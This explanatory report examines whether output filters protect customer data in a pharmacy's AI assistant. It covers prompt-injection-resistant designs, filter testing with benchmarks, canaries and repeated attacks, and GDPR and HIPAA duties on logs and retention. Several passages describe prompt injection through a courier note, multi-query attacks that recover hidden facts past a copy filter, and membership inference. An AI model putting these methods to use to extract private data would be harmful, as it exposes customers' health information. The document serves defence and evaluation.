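| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show my last order", and never receives the result | No help with requests that the pharmacy didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the courier's note | The plan can't change with events; the note can still affect what a message says |
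| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each note and returns only "delivered" or "not delivered" | Suits only tasks that divide into such small questions |
| Two models | A model with tools makes the decisions; another without tools reads untrusted text; software passes results between them | More complex to build; the second model can still return false text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program and ordinary software runs it | The program must provide for every outcome in advance |
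| Context minimisation | The product turns the customer's message into a query, then deletes the message before the model writes the answer | The answer may overlook details of the original question |

The code pattern comes from work by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, which the NCSC cites as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection by design. For a question about a late parcel, the pharmacy's model might write:

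```
order = my_order("latest")
note  = courier_note(order.parcel)
date  = extract_date(note)
reply("Your parcel should arrive on " + date)
```

The model writes all four lines before anything reads the note. The third line calls a second model that has no tools, and the software accepts the result only if it is a valid date. A malicious note could make the date wrong, but it couldn't add a fifth line that sends Ben's order to someone. The same restriction applies to honest notes, so if the courier has written that the parcel is damaged, the program has no step for telling Ben.

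Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest the action selector and context minimisation for a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot, a case close to the pharmacy's. They also recommend ordinary authentication to stop the chatbot from accessing other customers' orders. Another option is to have a person confirm each action, but the researchers warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones. The pharmacy could reserve confirmation for a few actions, such as changing an address or sending health information to a new recipient.

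### Fetching less

The pharmacy can also put less data in the prompt, which limits what an attacker could obtain. A question about a delivery date needs the parcel's status and perhaps the address. If the database query returns only those fields, the antidepressant isn't in the retrieved context, so no wording can extract it from there. When a customer asks about side effects, a separate query can fetch the medicine's name.

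The pharmacy can do this easily because its records have separate fields, but free text is harder to trim. Liu and colleagues describe one defence that dropped retrieved passages according to how closely they matched the question. It reduced copying, but it also lowered a score for how well the answers matched the expected text from 0.39 to 0.13. Another study they cite replaced names and similar items in the documents, and the search step then found up to 35% fewer of the relevant passages. A pharmacist's free-text notes would present the same problem, so the safest choice may be to give the assistant no access to them.

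### What the final layer still has to catch

With these controls in place, the pharmacy leaks much less data if an attacker weakens its filter. In the earlier invented case of 1,000 potential leaks, 80% reach the final layer if nothing stops them earlier. If deliberate attempts cut the filter's recall from 0.9 to 0.5, the number of leaks rises from 280 to 600 with no other safeguards, but only from about 6 to 12 with earlier safeguards that miss 2% of potential leaks. This assumes that the attack doesn't also weaken the earlier safeguards, which is more plausible for a rule that compares customer numbers than for a second detector.

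Some leaks would still reach the final layer. Suppose an employee files Ben's prescription under another customer's account. Access control then lets that customer see it, because it is labelled as theirs. Checking the answer against the account holder's details could catch the mistake, since this check doesn't rely on the label. It could also catch a leak from a new tool with a bug in its permission rule.

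Record permissions don't cover everything the model can repeat. If a developer has left a password in the system instructions, every customer's session includes it, and a check for secrets may be the last chance to keep it out of a reply. A final check may also be the last chance to catch an address that the model memorised in training. The layer can also apply fixed rules that need no judgement about intent, such as removing any link that doesn't lead to the pharmacy's or the courier's website.

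The hardest case for both kinds of control is someone who logs in as Ben with a stolen password. The database correctly returns Ben's records, and the name in the answer matches the account. The final layer could still mask all but the last four digits of a card number, because Ben rarely needs the rest. But it can't hide his medicines without also hiding them from Ben, so protecting those depends on verifying who has logged in, for example by asking for a second proof of identity before the assistant discusses a prescription.

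## How guardrails are tested and what a good score supports

The evidence premise is that testing can show the pharmacy how much its final layer catches. Before launch, besides any tests that regulators require, the pharmacy can run the filter on a public benchmark, try it on the assistant's own answers, plant fake records to see whether they leak, or hire people to attack the product. After launch, it can repeat these tests whenever something changes and monitor the live answers.

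### Where a test counts a failure

Suppose a stranger's question makes the search step fetch Ben Morgan's order. If no permission check removes the order, it reaches the model. If the model then repeats it and the filter misses it, it also reaches the stranger. A test can count a failure at any of these three points, and the rates can differ widely. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the search step retrieved unauthorised text for 86.1% of queries, but the reported rates of leaks in the answers were only 41.3% and 29.5%. The study found those leaks by matching keywords, so it could have missed paraphrases.

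The pharmacy could draw the wrong conclusion from either count alone. The number of leaked answers depends on how often the model repeats what it has read, which may change when the pharmacy switches models. The number of wrongly retrieved records doesn't measure how well the final layer works, because that layer runs after retrieval.

Only 21 of the 118 studies in the survey mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. Although 108 studies reported that their defence improved protection, the most popular test sets were general-knowledge questions, which contain little private data to leak. A low leak rate is also weak evidence that a defence works unless the attack succeeds without the defence. In one experiment on clinical notes, the attack recovered almost nothing even from the unprotected system.

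One entry in the survey looks like strong support for output filters, because the share of documents that leaked fell from 0.875 to zero. The original paper gives a different picture. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, put one made-up private item in each of 100 English documents and tried to get an assistant to reveal it with three differently worded requests. A document counted as leaked if any of the three succeeded. The output filter had patterns for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers. With requests in English, the results were:

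| Items counted | Safeguards | Documents that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers | Output filter | 0 of 60 |
| Names and addresses | Output filter | 35 of 40 |
| All items | Output filter | 35 of 100 |
| Names and addresses | Output filter and a check on the request | 0 of 40 |

The 0.875 is therefore the leak rate with the output filter running. The fall to zero came from adding a language model that read each request and refused those that seemed intended to extract private data. Every request in the test was such an attempt, and the model refused all the English ones, so a check that refused everything would have scored just as well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how many harmless requests the model would refuse. Even with both safeguards, 3 of 40 documents leaked with requests in Arabic, and 7 of 40 with requests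 in Swahili.

The table also shows that the same output filter has a leak rate of 0%, 35% or 87.5%, depending on which items the test counts.

### Errors in benchmark labels

A benchmark is a set of texts with the private items already labelled. It lets the pharmacy compare several filters quickly and cheaply, but their scores can only be as accurate as the labels.

When de Bourcy and colleagues at OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on PII-Masking-300k, they noticed that many apparent false alarms were private items that the benchmark had failed to label. They had GPT-5.4 review the items that the filter had flagged but the benchmark had not. It marked about 10,000 of them, in about 8,000 texts, as missing labels. People checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. When the team stopped counting the marked items as errors, precision rose from 0.940 to 0.968.

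OpenAI also ran the same review on items that the benchmark had labelled but the filter had not flagged. Here the model agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time, so OpenAI did not apply the corrections. That was the cautious choice, because deleting those labels would have raised the filter's measured recall.

Neither review could find a private item that both the benchmark and the filter had missed. Suppose a set of texts contains 100 private items and the benchmark labels 90 of them. The filter finds 88 of the labelled items and 2 of the 10 unlabelled ones. Its measured recall is 88/90, or 98%, but its true recall is 90%. A review of apparent false alarms would find the 2 unlabelled items that the filter found, but not the 8 that it missed.

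People can also disagree about what deserves a label. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, wrote detailed definitions of 12 kinds of identifier and had a language model relabel two benchmarks. In one benchmark, the new and original labels differed widely in five categories, including passport and credit card numbers. Of the texts that either set marked as containing such a number, 59% to 86% were marked only in the original set. For example, the original labels mark the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport.

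The new labels are imperfect too. When Hsu and Berlin gave two other models a sample of the disagreements, the models' answers matched the new labels only 68% and 72% of the time. The choice of labels also affected how the filters compared. Hsu and Berlin's own detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under their labels, but in 9 of 14 under the original ones. The pharmacy should therefore write down what it wants a filter to catch before it compares products.

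Even with good labels, a score may not carry over to other text, as Uppala's widely varying results for Privacy Filter showed. Deliberately hard test sets help find weaknesses but are a poor guide to everyday error rates. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) gives this warning about its own guardrail, which had a precision of 0.733 and a recall of 0.688 on such a set.

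### A million answers a day

Suppose a business much larger than the pharmacy sends a million answers a day, and 10,000 of them contain something that must not go out. Its filter has a recall of 98% and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers. On an average day:

| | Blocked | Delivered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains something that must not go out | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
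| Total | 19,700 | 980,300 | 1,000,000 |

The filter lets through 200 leaks a day, or 73,000 a year. It wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless answers, but about half of its blocks are mistakes because harmless answers outnumber leaks 99 to 1. On a benchmark where half the texts contained something private, the same filter's precision, the share of its blocks that are correct, would be 99%. Precision measured on a benchmark therefore doesn't apply to a product where leaks are much rarer.

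A recall of 98% would be good by the standards of medical text. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes about 95% as the practical benchmark for finding direct identifiers in clinical notes, and some leakage as unavoidable. A recall of 95% would mean 500 leaks a day in this example.

### Finding the leaks in a product's own answers

Testing the filter on the product's own answers avoids the mismatch between benchmark and product, but leaks are hard to find there because they are rare. In the example, about 1 in 4,900 delivered answers contains a leak. Someone who read 1,000 delivered answers would find no leak about four times in five, and might wrongly conclude that the filter misses almost nothing.

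A language model can read far more answers than a person can. Walia and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to look for names and other details that their redaction tool, bc2, had left in police reports. Because bc2 also runs on a language model, the two could have the same blind spots. The researchers therefore had people label a small random sample and used those labels to correct the model's estimate. In its simplest form, the correction is

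corrected rate = model's rate on everything + (people's rate − model's rate) on the sample

Suppose the model flags leaks in 2.0% of a large set of answers. In a random sample of 500, people find 15 leaks (3.0%) and the model flags 9 (1.8%). The corrected rate is 2.0% + 3.0% − 1.8% = 3.2%. The correction works best when leaks are fairly common. If only 1 answer in 4,900 leaked, a random sample of 500 would probably contain no leaks, so it couldn't be used to estimate how many the model misses.

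Planted canaries avoid this problem because the tester knows how many there are. The pharmacy could create 3,000 fake customers, give the assistant access to their records in a test copy of the product, and ask for their details from other accounts. Every canary that appears in an answer is a leak, so no judge is needed. Dragos used the same principle to detect theft from model hosts.

The results apply only to the kinds of data that the canaries imitate. If all the fake customers have common English names, the test can't show how well the filter protects people with other names. A search for the exact canary also misses paraphrases of it. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a set of security tests for AI agents, adds that security claims should distinguish disclosing a canary from taking a forbidden action. An assistant might reveal no canaries but change a stranger's delivery address, and a single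 combined score wouldn't show which kind of failure occurred.

### What a test with no failures proves

Suppose the filter catches all 3,000 canaries. If its true miss rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect result in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a perfect result only 5% of the time:

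(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

This rule, which also applied to Dragos's unused canaries, gives an upper limit of about 1 in 1,000 for 3,000 trials without a failure. The large business has 10,000 answers a day that ought to be stopped, so a perfect test result is still compatible with up to about 10 leaks a day. Smaller tests prove much less. Li and colleagues put the upper limit for their result of 0 out of 40 at about 6.3%.

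Only trials that contain something to catch count towards *n*. A random sample of 3,000 of the business's answers would include about 30 such trials, so even if the filter caught everything, its true miss rate could still be nearly 10%. The trials also need to differ from one another. If a tester turns 30 sentences into 3,000 by swapping in new names, and the filter's mistakes depend mostly on the sentence, the test gives little more evidence than 30 trials would.

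### Repeated attempts

In authorised adversarial testing, a company allows people to attack its product and report what they find. A successful attack proves that the product has a weakness, but if every attack fails, the company knows only that these testers did not find one in the time they had.

The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is

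1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A filter with a 2% miss rate has an 18% chance of letting through at least one of 10 attempts, rising to 64% for 50 attempts and 87% for 100. The same calculation applies to accidental leaks. If faults elsewhere in the product put one customer's details into 50 answers meant for other people, the filter has a 64% chance of letting at least one through.

Real attempts often aren't independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk when the same attempt always has the same result. For example, a fixed pattern that blocks a text once will block it every time, so repeating the request doesn't help an attacker unless the model's answer changes. The formula also overstates the risk when some targets are much harder than others. Single attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, 30 independent attempts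 would almost certainly include a success, but even 200 real attempts included one only 78.6% of the time.

The formula's estimate is too low when an attacker learns from each reply. Liu and colleagues tested an output filter that removed any run of eight words copied from a protected document. The filter stopped all copying of longer passages, but the attacker could still recover facts. With one model, the attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. If the attempts had been independent, the figure after three would have been about 10%. The test covered only 40 documents, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A company that allowed its testers one query each would have badly underestimated the risk.

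### Two filters that miss the same things

Adding a second filter that also has 98% recall would cut the 200 daily leaks to 4 if the two filters' errors were independent, but would stop none of them if both filters missed the same answers.

Cases in between depend on ρ, the correlation between the two filters' misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share of inputs that get past both as

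*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. With both at 2%, and 10,000 answers that ought to be stopped, this comes to 4 + 196ρ leaks a day:

| Correlation between misses | Leaks a day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 102 |
| 1 | 200 |

Even a modest correlation between two filters' errors removes much of the expected benefit of using both. The filters may miss the same items because they learned from similar data, or because some items, such as an unusual name with no context, are hard for any filter to recognise. Buying the filters from different vendors doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

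Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against harmful requests, first separately and then together. Estimates from the separate tests were too low, both for attacks that got through and for harmless requests refused. The predicted refusal rate for harmless requests was 60%, but the measured rate was 83%. The pharmacy can't use these numbers, because the safeguards weren't checking for personal data and the models were old, but it can use the same method and test its complete set of safeguards on the same inputs.

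A second filter also adds false alarms. If a product gives 990,000 harmless answers a day and each filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, adding the second filter raises the number blocked from 9,900 to about 19,700, assuming the filters' errors are independent. Two filters that make different mistakes catch more leaks than two that make the same mistakes, but they also block more harmless answers.

### The cost of false alarms

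If a guardrail wrongly blocks a customer's question about when a prescription will arrive, the customer may phone the pharmacy, go without the medicine for longer or stop using the assistant. *TWGuard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail for Taiwan, reports from field experience that false alarms can make a product substantially worse to use and raise its maintenance costs.

A filter can raise many false alarms and still miss personal data. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined transcripts of maths lessons after a company had used Presidio software to remove personal data. Over 90% of the items flagged as phone numbers and over 99% of those flagged as driving licence numbers were not personal data. Removing numbers from a maths lesson can make it useless. The software also missed 159 names.

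The pharmacy can compare the two kinds of error by looking at the effect of changing the threshold. In the example of a million answers, suppose a lower threshold raises recall from 98% to 99% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. It would prevent 100 more leaks a day and block 19,800 more harmless answers. The change is worth making only if the average leak does at least 198 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked answer. That could well be true if the leak reveals a prescription to a stranger, but it probably isn't if it reveals a delivery date.

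F1 can't settle this, because it gives precision and recall equal weight. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes software for removing identifiers from clinical notes, recommends reporting precision and recall as a pair, since a leaked identifier has different consequences from a wrongly removed medical term. A company that needs a single score can use

*F*ᵦ = (1 + β²)*PR*/(β²*P* + *R*)

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. This equals F1 when β is 1, and gives more weight to recall as β rises.

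The right weight depends on what happens after a flag. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) compared two responses in a clinical assistant, using a model that predicted which queries would end in a rejection. For withholding answers, it set β at 0.12, which gave a precision of 0.88 and three false alarms in the test set. For showing a warning, it used a β of 2 or more, which caught 94% to 99% of the rejections. This produced more false alarms, but an unnecessary warning is less of a problem for the user than a missing answer. The pharmacy could also block only when the filter's confidence is high, and ask the customer to confirm their identity in doubtful cases.

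### The people behind an average

A very high average score can still leave many people exposed. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) combined 13 detectors and replaced anything that any of them flagged. On 400 German clinical letters, the combination found 99.98% of the words in people's names. It left one of 2,800 names visible, affecting one of 270 patients. But across all the types of identifier that the system was meant to replace, 9.5% of the letters and 13.3% of the patients still had something exposed. The system also altered about 13% of the ordinary words.

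The share of patients exposed is higher than the share of letters with a miss because some patients have several letters, and a miss in any one of them exposes the patient. The pharmacy should therefore count the customers affected as well as the items missed.

Pooled scores can also hide poor performance in one language. On a collection of news and other texts, the 13 detectors found 80.1% of the identifying words overall, but 98.9% in English and 61.4% in Arabic. The pharmacy would need enough trials in each group of customers to make the same claim for every group. If only 150 of its 3,000 canaries have Arabic names, catching all 150 would still be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2% for those customers.

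### Tests after launch

A test result applies only to the version of the product that the company tested. A new model may phrase its answers differently, and a new tool may fetch a kind of data that the filter was not tested on. Walia and colleagues point out that a fully manual review would have to start again after every change to bc2, which is one reason they automated theirs. The pharmacy can rerun a fixed set of tests automatically before each release. These tests are good at catching old faults that return, but they become less informative as staff adjust the filter to pass them. The pharmacy would therefore need to set aside some examples that staff never use to adjust the filter, and replace them from time to time.

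Monitoring the live product covers real customers and mistakes, but it counts only the failures that somebody notices and reports. Prosecutors' offices that used bc2 in 2025 reported incomplete redaction in 0.698% of the reports it processed. In Walia and colleagues' test of the latest version, 3.3% of narratives still contained something that the law required bc2 to remove. The two figures cover different documents and partly different versions, and the test was strict about borderline cases, but busy prosecutors probably didn't report every unredacted name they saw. A customer who receives a stranger's address may not report it either, and the stranger usually won't know that it was disclosed.

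The number of blocks is easier to monitor but harder to interpret. If the large business's filter goes from 19,700 blocks a day to 12,000, the assistant may be leaking less, or the filter may have stopped detecting some kinds of private data. Sending a few hundred canaries through the live product each day would help show which has happened.

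## What data protection law accepts from a guardrail

The last premise, legal sufficiency, is that the law accepts the final layer as meeting the pharmacy's duties. If the pharmacy serves customers in the EU, most of those duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data for the controller and only on the controller's instructions, according to *AI system development* (2026) by the CNIL, France's data protection regulator. The pharmacy is the controller for its customers' orders, and the company that hosts its model is usually a processor.

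The GDPR also bans the use of health data unless an exception applies. Pharmacy orders reveal people's health, so the pharmacy needs an exception before its assistant reads them, and a filter can't provide one.

### What a final layer adds to each duty

Data minimisation means using only the personal data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for a purpose. A filter that removes the name of an antidepressant from an answer about delivery minimises the data only in that last disclosure, because the model's host has already received the name. A narrower database query would minimise the data at every step.

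A filter is most useful for meeting the GDPR's duty of security, which requires measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. The duty doesn't require a company to prevent every leak, so an imperfect filter can be part of an adequate set of measures. A filter alone would be hard to defend for health data, because adding access control would prevent far more leaks and is established and inexpensive.

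Protection by design requires the controller to build in safeguards when it plans a product and to keep them while the product runs. By default, the product should also use only the data each purpose needs. A filter that the pharmacy planned from the start can be part of such a design. If the pharmacy adds the filter later because its assistant can read all 40,000 customers' orders, the assistant still has access by default to more data than it needs.

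The controller must carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. A pharmacy that passes health data through a language model will probably need one. The assessment sets out the risks and the measures against them, so it would include the filter and its measured miss rate, preferably broken down by language and type of name. If the risk is still high after all the measures, the pharmacy must consult the regulator before it starts processing.

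Under the current rule, the controller must also report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A blocked answer hasn't reached a stranger, but it may be the first sign of a fault that has let others through. Suppose a filter with 90% recall blocks nine answers in an hour, each containing another customer's address. It would be expected to catch nine out of ten, so about one more has probably gone out. A pharmacy that counts the nine blocked answers as successes and doesn't investigate could miss a breach that it has to report.

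Under the accountability principle, the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with all of these duties. The filter's test results and records of blocked answers are therefore useful to the pharmacy, even when the results are disappointing.

### Counting the same filter twice

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) mentions output filters by name. The board adopted it at the request of the Irish regulator, to guide national regulators in cases about AI models. The filters appear in a discussion of legitimate interest, one of the legal bases on which a company may use personal data. A company that relies on it has to pass three steps:

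1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. The processing is necessary for that interest, and no less intrusive way would do.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned don't override it.

If the third step seems likely to go against the company, the company can add mitigating measures to change the balance. For a product in use, the EDPB's examples include output filters and other technical measures that prevent the storage, regurgitation or generation of personal data.

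Measures that the GDPR requires anyway do not count as mitigation. Suppose the pharmacy relies on legitimate interest to use old chats about deliveries to improve its assistant, and promises that a filter will keep one customer's details out of another's answers. If it already needs that filter for adequate security, it can't also count it as mitigation in the balancing test. It would have to offer something more, such as an unconditional opt-out before it uses anyone's chats, which is another of the EDPB's examples. The board leaves regulators to decide case by case which measures go beyond what the GDPR requires.

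### When a model counts as anonymous

A filter would help a company far more if it took the product outside the GDPR altogether. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, and some developers argue that a finished model contains only numbers and no personal data. The EDPB accepts that this can be true of some models trained on personal data, but not all, because training can leave extractable information about people in a model's parameters.

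For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

- that someone extracts the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model
- that someone obtains such data through queries, whether or not they meant to

The assessment covers any means reasonably likely to be used by the controller or anyone else, including people who were never supposed to have access. It takes account of the time and money they would need, the technology available and what else they might know.

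The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", but it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for any person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. Suppose a model learned from data about ten million people, and the chance of obtaining a given person's address is one in a million for nearly all of them. For one woman, whose address appeared on hundreds of web pages, it is 20%. She barely affects the average, but the model fails the test because of her. Models tend to memorise repeated data and rare data first, according to the CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Filters are more likely to miss uncommon names, so they may give the least protection to some of the people whose data a model is most likely to have memorised.

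The EDPB tells regulators to examine four areas of a model's design: the choice of sources, the preparation of the data, the training method and measures on the model's output. It notes that output measures may lower the likelihood of obtaining data through queries without affecting the likelihood of extracting it directly from the model, and says that an evaluation of anonymity should consider direct access to the model. Someone who has a copy of the model can run it without the filter, so a final layer can lower only the first likelihood. No item on the EDPB's list is conclusive by itself, for or against anonymity.

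Passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only, and regulators should look at how often, how widely and how well the company tested. If a regulator can't confirm from the company's documents that its measures were effective, it may find a breach of accountability. Jambert and De Cicco (2025), writing for the board's secretariat in *The EDPB Consistency Opinion 28/2024 on AI models*, say that the GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymised model, "but the bar is high".

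Even if the model counted as anonymous, the pharmacy would still have nearly all its data protection duties. The EDPB says that if a company uses an anonymous model to process personal data it collects later, the GDPR applies to that processing. Ben Morgan's order is personal data whether or not the model that processes it is anonymous.

### A guarded system around a model that isn't anonymous

The CNIL's guidance seems more permissive. Under it, the use of a system could fall outside the GDPR even if someone with direct access to the underlying model could extract personal data, provided the safeguards around the model are robust enough to make the likelihood of identifying people insignificant.

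The first safeguard is to prevent any user, even a malicious one, from reaching the model directly or recovering it through the system by any means reasonably likely to be used. The others are restrictions on who can use the system, changes to the model's outputs, and security measures such as encryption and strong authentication. A contract that forbids customers from extracting data can add to these safeguards but can't replace them.

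The provider then has to attack its own system and document the results. The CNIL expects such tests in most cases for a model on its own and in every case for a system with a guardrail. The provider may also need to address known ways around output filters in its documentation. The CNIL recommends that the provider share or publish enough of this documentation for its customers to check the claim.

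Testing should start with the easiest attacks. In one of the CNIL's examples, a hospital trains a model on public text and then on medical reports with the patients' names replaced. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there, which takes less work, but it then has to assume that the medical reports are just as easy to extract and plan for that. Or it can try harder attacks to find out whether they are.

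A filter would not detect some of the attacks the CNIL lists. One is membership inference, which tries to learn whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The CNIL gives the example of a network that recognises household appliances from energy use. The network may be noticeably more confident about homes it was trained on, especially if they have an unusual appliance, and that confidence can reveal which households were in the training data. The output contains no name or address, so a PII detector would find nothing to remove.

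### Who holds the model and who uses the system

The EDPB and the CNIL don't directly contradict each other, because the EDPB considers whether a model is anonymous, while the CNIL considers whether the GDPR covers the use of a system containing a non-anonymous model. A company that holds the model can switch the filter off, but a customer who reaches it only through a guarded service can't. The same safeguards can therefore be enough for the customer and irrelevant for the company.

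The CNIL's approach is still in some tension with the EDPB's opinion. The EDPB expects a company that deploys a non-anonymous model developed by someone else to check that the developer didn't build it unlawfully. The CNIL's approach could free some of these companies from GDPR duties over the training data. The EDPB's opinion is about models, and it neither rules this out nor endorses it. A pharmacy in France could rely on the CNIL's approach with more confidence than one in another EU country, whose regulator might disagree.

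The GDPR would apply roughly as follows if the model isn't anonymous:

| Company | Direct access to the model? | Personal data from training | Customers' orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Yes | GDPR applies | GDPR applies if it receives prompts |
| The company that hosts the model | Yes | GDPR applies | GDPR applies, usually as a processor |
| A pharmacy that rents the model through a guarded service | No | May fall outside the GDPR, on the CNIL's view, if attack tests support it | GDPR applies |
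| A pharmacy that runs a downloaded copy | Yes | GDPR applies | GDPR applies |

The last row complicates the earlier case for self-hosting, because by running an open model the pharmacy would hold whatever personal data the model contains. Self-hosting would probably still be better, since the pharmacy's prompts contain current prescriptions and the model's training data is mostly about people unconnected to the pharmacy. But the pharmacy would need to include the model in its impact assessment.

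### The privacy cost of the check

A filter has to read personal data to find it, and under the GDPR that also counts as processing. It reads every answer, including the great majority that have nothing wrong in them. A small filter on the pharmacy's own server adds little risk, but a judge hosted elsewhere adds more.

Logs are a bigger problem. David C of the NCSC advises companies to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. The CNIL also lists usage logs among its security measures. But data minimisation requires the pharmacy to store no more than it needs, and the pharmacy may be keeping the same prompts that it pays its host not to retain.

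A pharmacy's full log of conversations is also a collection of health data. The EDPB quotes a ruling by the EU's highest court on data items that a company collects in bulk and can't separate when it collects them. If one item is sensitive, the ban on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. The pharmacy's log looks similar, since it mixes delivery times with medicines.

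The amount of data at risk in a log is easy to estimate:

conversations stored = conversations a day × days kept

With 10,000 conversations a day, a 30-day log holds 300,000 conversations and a 7-day log holds 70,000, so an intruder who opens the shorter log gets less than a quarter as much. But the pharmacy also loses evidence sooner. If it learns of a breach a month after it happened, a 7-day log will no longer cover it.

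Masking the log with the same filter that checks the answers removes only the personal data that the filter recognises. Any it misses stays in the log in plain text, including the leaks that the pharmacy would be looking for. The pharmacy also can't tell from the log which of the masked items were false alarms, because the originals are gone.

The three-step test for legitimate interest suggests a workable compromise. The EDPB gives better detection of threats to an information system as an example of an interest that may be legitimate, so the harder question is whether a less intrusive measure would be enough. The pharmacy could store the time, tool calls, failed permission checks and filter verdict for every conversation, and keep the full text only of flagged ones, for a short period and with few people allowed to read it. It would then miss an attack that is visible only in the wording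 of unflagged conversations. That seems acceptable for a pharmacy with strict access control, because such an attack couldn't reach other customers' orders. It would be harder to accept if the filter were the only safeguard, so a company that relies heavily on a filter has a stronger reason to store everything its customers type.

### Flagged conversations at two laboratories

The companies that supply the models run their own checks for misuse, and these also affect how long data survives. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat flagged conversations differently from ordinary ones. For business customers who use the models through their own software, the terms are:

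| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts and answers | Deleted within 30 days | Abuse-monitoring logs kept for up to 30 days |
| Flagged conversations | Kept for up to 2 years; classifier scores for up to 7 | Kept longer if the law requires it, or if reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or others from harm |
| Zero data retention | By agreement | By approval, with further conditions |
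| Main exceptions to zero retention | 30 days for the most capable models, unless the customer qualifies for an exemption | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |

Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the two- and seven-year limits, which apply when Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat as violating its usage policy. OpenAI's developer terms set no fixed limit. Anthropic's limits are long, but a pharmacy can state them in its impact assessment.

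False alarms matter as well. A pharmacy's customers ask about maximum doses and dangerous combinations of drugs, and a classifier could wrongly flag these questions as harmful. Suppose Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 of the pharmacy's 10,000 daily conversations, and Anthropic keeps each flagged conversation for two years. At 10 a day, it would eventually be storing about 7,300 harmless conversations about people's medicines.

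Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the rule exists because some misuse is visible only across many requests and would be missed if each request were checked separately and deleted. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic is introducing an alternative for organisations whose privacy or regulatory duties make retention difficult, and some of them can use its Fable models with zero retention.

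OpenAI is trying to find such patterns without storing the text. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, August 2026) described a system called Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI was testing with early customers. The system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI planned to start introducing it in September and to publish a technical paper. If it works well, it would weaken the argument that effective monitoring requires retention, and therefore that storing prompts is "necessary" under the GDPR.

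A host that keeps flagged conversations to enforce its own usage policy is arguably acting as a controller, because it decides why and how to use them. The pharmacy should settle this in its contract with the host and tell its customers about it, because neither a filter on the pharmacy's answers nor a promise in its privacy notice controls what the host keeps.

Staff can bypass all these terms by pasting an order into a personal chatbot account. Zero data retention has never covered consumer ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out.

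### Two American rules

US law sometimes requires a company to keep data that its customer wanted deleted. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material, so when a classifier flags an image, OpenAI keeps it for human review, even if it has promised the customer zero data retention.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, is closer to how a PII filter works. It covers most American pharmacies, and its privacy rule lets them treat health data as de-identified if they remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, account numbers and any date about the patient more specific than a year. They must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what is left. The European test is much more open-ended, because a company has to consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify someone.

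The list still requires complete removal, which filters don't achieve, particularly for dates. It also helps little with the assistant's answers, which have to identify the customer's own order, but it could help with logs that the pharmacy wants to keep for analysis. Under HIPAA's second route, a qualified expert determines that the risk of identification is very small, which is closer to the European test.

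### What regulators can do after a leak

A regulator that finds a company has broken the GDPR can fine it or temporarily limit the processing. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, the regulator can order the developer to delete some or all of the training data, or the model itself. The EDPB says the response should be proportionate and take into account the risk to people, the seriousness of the violation, the volume of data, and what is technically and financially feasible.

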